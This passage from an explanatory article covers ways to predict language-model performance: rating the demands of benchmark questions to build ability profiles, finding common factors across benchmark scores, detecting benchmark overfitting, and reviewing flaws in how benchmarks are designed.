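- One is for atypicality, meaning how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, in tests or on the web.
- One is for volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need.

For example, in one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble without Sally knowing, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with quantities. A separate rating gives the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

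GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus ratings of five people. Agreement averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

The researchers then built an ability profile for each of 15 models. They did this for one demand at a time:

1. They selected the questions on which no other demand had a higher level. This makes it less likely that a model fails for some other reason.
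2. They calculated the share of correct answers at each level.
3. They fitted a curve to these shares. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success.

The curve has roughly this form, where k determines how steeply it falls:

P(correct) = 1 / [1 + exp(k × (level − ability))]

Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If k were 1, it would answer 79% of level 3 questions and 33% of level 5 questions correctly. Unlike an average score, the ability doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. The model answered 62% of the questions behind this curve correctly. Adding many copies of the level 5 questions would lower that average to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

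Comparing a model's profile with a new question's ratings gives a rough prediction. If the question requires logical reasoning at level 4 and the model's ability is 2, the model will probably fail, even if it scores high on knowledge of the subject. For more exact predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model, using its results on other questions. Each classifier averages the predictions of many decision trees to estimate, from a question's 19 ratings, the probability that the model will answer correctly.

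They compared this with two classifiers that used the text of the question instead of the ratings. The table gives each classifier's AUC, which is how often it ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| What the classifier uses | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
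|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The question's text, read by a fine-tuned Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| The question's text, as an average of word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Predictions based on the ratings held up better on new benchmarks than predictions based on the text. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something about difficulty that different benchmarks share. But an AUC of 0.75 means that when a prompt the model answers correctly is compared with one it gets wrong, the prediction ranks them in the wrong order one time in four. That limits its use for someone with a single important prompt. The AUC for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, was 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline on new benchmarks partly to having too few very hard questions and partly to combinations of demands that their questions don't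 cover.

Predictions for a large batch of prompts should be more useful. On new benchmarks, the predicted chances of success differed from the actual success rates by about 4 points on average. A law firm could have a language model rate a thousand of its prompts and then estimate how many another model would handle well, without marking any answers.

The firm would be assuming that its prompts resemble the benchmark questions in every important way that the ratings don't capture. Most of the questions have definite answers, and only about 300 were suitable for measuring how well models understand other minds. Overfitting shared across all 20 benchmarks would also mislead the classifier. If practice had raised a model's score on every benchmark, the classifier would learn the inflated success rates and correctly predict an inflated score on the held-out benchmark. The atypicality rating is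 meant to account for familiar questions, but it relies on GPT-4o's judgement of what is common rather than a record of any model's training data.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the version of this research published in *Nature*, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be the AUC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 in the earlier version of the paper. Accuracy would be less informative than AUC because o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success for it would be right 84% of the time.

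### What benchmark scores have in common

Evaluators can also predict performance from the pattern of scores across benchmarks, instead of rating the questions. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. We can therefore predict a model's rank in coding fairly well from its rank in mathematics.

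A common factor summarises this pattern with one number per model. After putting all the benchmarks on the same scale, the analyst fits

scoreᵢⱼ = wⱼ × gᵢ + eᵢⱼ

- gᵢ is the common factor for model i.
- wⱼ is how strongly scores on benchmark j rise with it.
- eᵢⱼ is the part of the score that the factor doesn't explain.

Principal component analysis, the simplest method, chooses g and w to make the unexplained parts as small as possible overall. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the factor explains [1 + (K − 1) × r] / K of the variance. For five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.875, that is 90%.

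Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports exactly this share for 19 models on five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds only about half on a larger and more varied set. Krakauer gives 40% to 60% as typical for tests of human intelligence.

Some of the correlation exists only because newer models are better at everything. Suppose two abilities are unrelated among models released in the same year, but both improve from year to year. If the differences between years account for three-quarters of the variance in each score, the scores will have a correlation of 0.75 when all the years are combined. Someone choosing between two of this year's models would still learn nothing about one ability from a score on the other. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises its correlations.

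Krakauer looked at shorter periods and found that the factor explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. The drop could mean that models have become more specialised, but with only four models, the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

Model size has a similar effect. In his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the common factor often stood in for the number of parameters. He proposes a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn determine the scores, with some measurement error. It predicted results on tasks left out of the analysis better than an existing method that didn't separate size from ability.

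### When one score stands out

A common factor can help identify a benchmark that a model may have overfitted. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single index and publishes curves showing the expected score on each benchmark for a model with a given index. Suppose a model's results on other benchmarks predict a score of 60% on this one, and most models score within 5 points of their predictions. A score of 80% would be a good reason to look for leaked questions or training aimed at that benchmark. The evaluator should leave that benchmark out of the prediction, because its high score would otherwise raise the prediction.

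An unusually high score could also reflect a real strength. After removing the common factor, Epoch AI found a weaker second pattern, in which some models did well on agent tasks but less well on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, so the pattern may reflect a difference in skill rather than overfitting.

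Predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others can't detect overfitting that affects all the benchmarks equally. Suppose a developer trains a model specifically for one benchmark out of ten and gains 20 points on it. That score will stand out from the other nine. But if the developer does the same for all ten and gains 20 points on each, the predicted scores also rise by 20 points, and the gain is counted as part of the model's general ability.

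Adding more benchmarks doesn't solve this problem. Kearns argues that combining many measurements should improve estimates of ability even if individual benchmarks have faults. Independent faults, such as a few wrong answers in each answer key, do tend to cancel out, but combining scores doesn't help if the same practice has inflated them all.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. They found that a general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone, with an AUC of 0.95 against 0.90. Who submitted a model explained about 9% of the variance in scores, more than the model's architecture did. This could be because some contributors prepared their models more thoroughly for the leaderboard, but submitter information also captures differences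 in training and documentation, so it isn't a measure of overfitting.

### General ability or one style of test?

People who think these correlations reflect a general ability can point to the variety of the benchmarks. Epoch AI's common factor gives similar weights to graduate science questions, competition mathematics, programming and games, and a habit of answering multiple-choice questions couldn't explain success on all of these. Krakauer concludes that AI models have general intelligence in the strict sense used in psychological testing. He also distinguishes a statistical summary of test scores from a single capacity that causes them, and the correlations establish only the summary.

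Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it helps with all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but only in the deep world would progress on the benchmarks be likely to help with a prompt that no developer has prepared for.

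The correlations also depend on which tests researchers include. The *ADELE technical blog* reports that one study of language models found three separate factors and another found only one. If benchmark designers tend to choose the same kinds of task, the common factor may reflect their choice of tasks as much as it reflects the models.

The largest review of benchmark design suggests that they often do. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, narrowed them down to 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models, and had 29 experts assess them. Their main findings were:

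- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 81% scored at least some answers by exact match.
- About 43% reused material from earlier benchmarks.
- In 12% of cases, the designers relied entirely on data that were easy to obtain, and another 27% did so in part. Only 17% used any random sampling.
- Although 78% defined what they meant to measure, almost half of those definitions were contested.
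- Only 16% used statistical tests or gave margins of error when comparing results.

One of their examples shows why convenient data are a problem for prediction. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

The review leaves out company benchmarks that weren't published at these conferences, and usually only one expert assessed each article in full. When two experts assessed the same articles, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But a separate review for the European Commission, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises, also found that benchmarks often fail to measure what they claim to.

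Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define what they want to measure, exclude unrelated skills, choose representative tasks, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. Designers should also prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to. Following this advice would make each benchmark a better guide to the task it represents, but it wouldn't settle whether success on that task carries over to others.

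Epoch AI suggests testing this with an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual, to see whether scores on it follow the common factor. The evaluators should publish their predictions first, and compare models of similar size and age so that general progress doesn't create the correlation. Accurate predictions on several such benchmarks would be strong evidence for the deep explanation. However, it is hard to know what counts as unusual for a model whose training data are secret. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract more attention, so a collection of well-known examples would make the common factor look less useful than it is.
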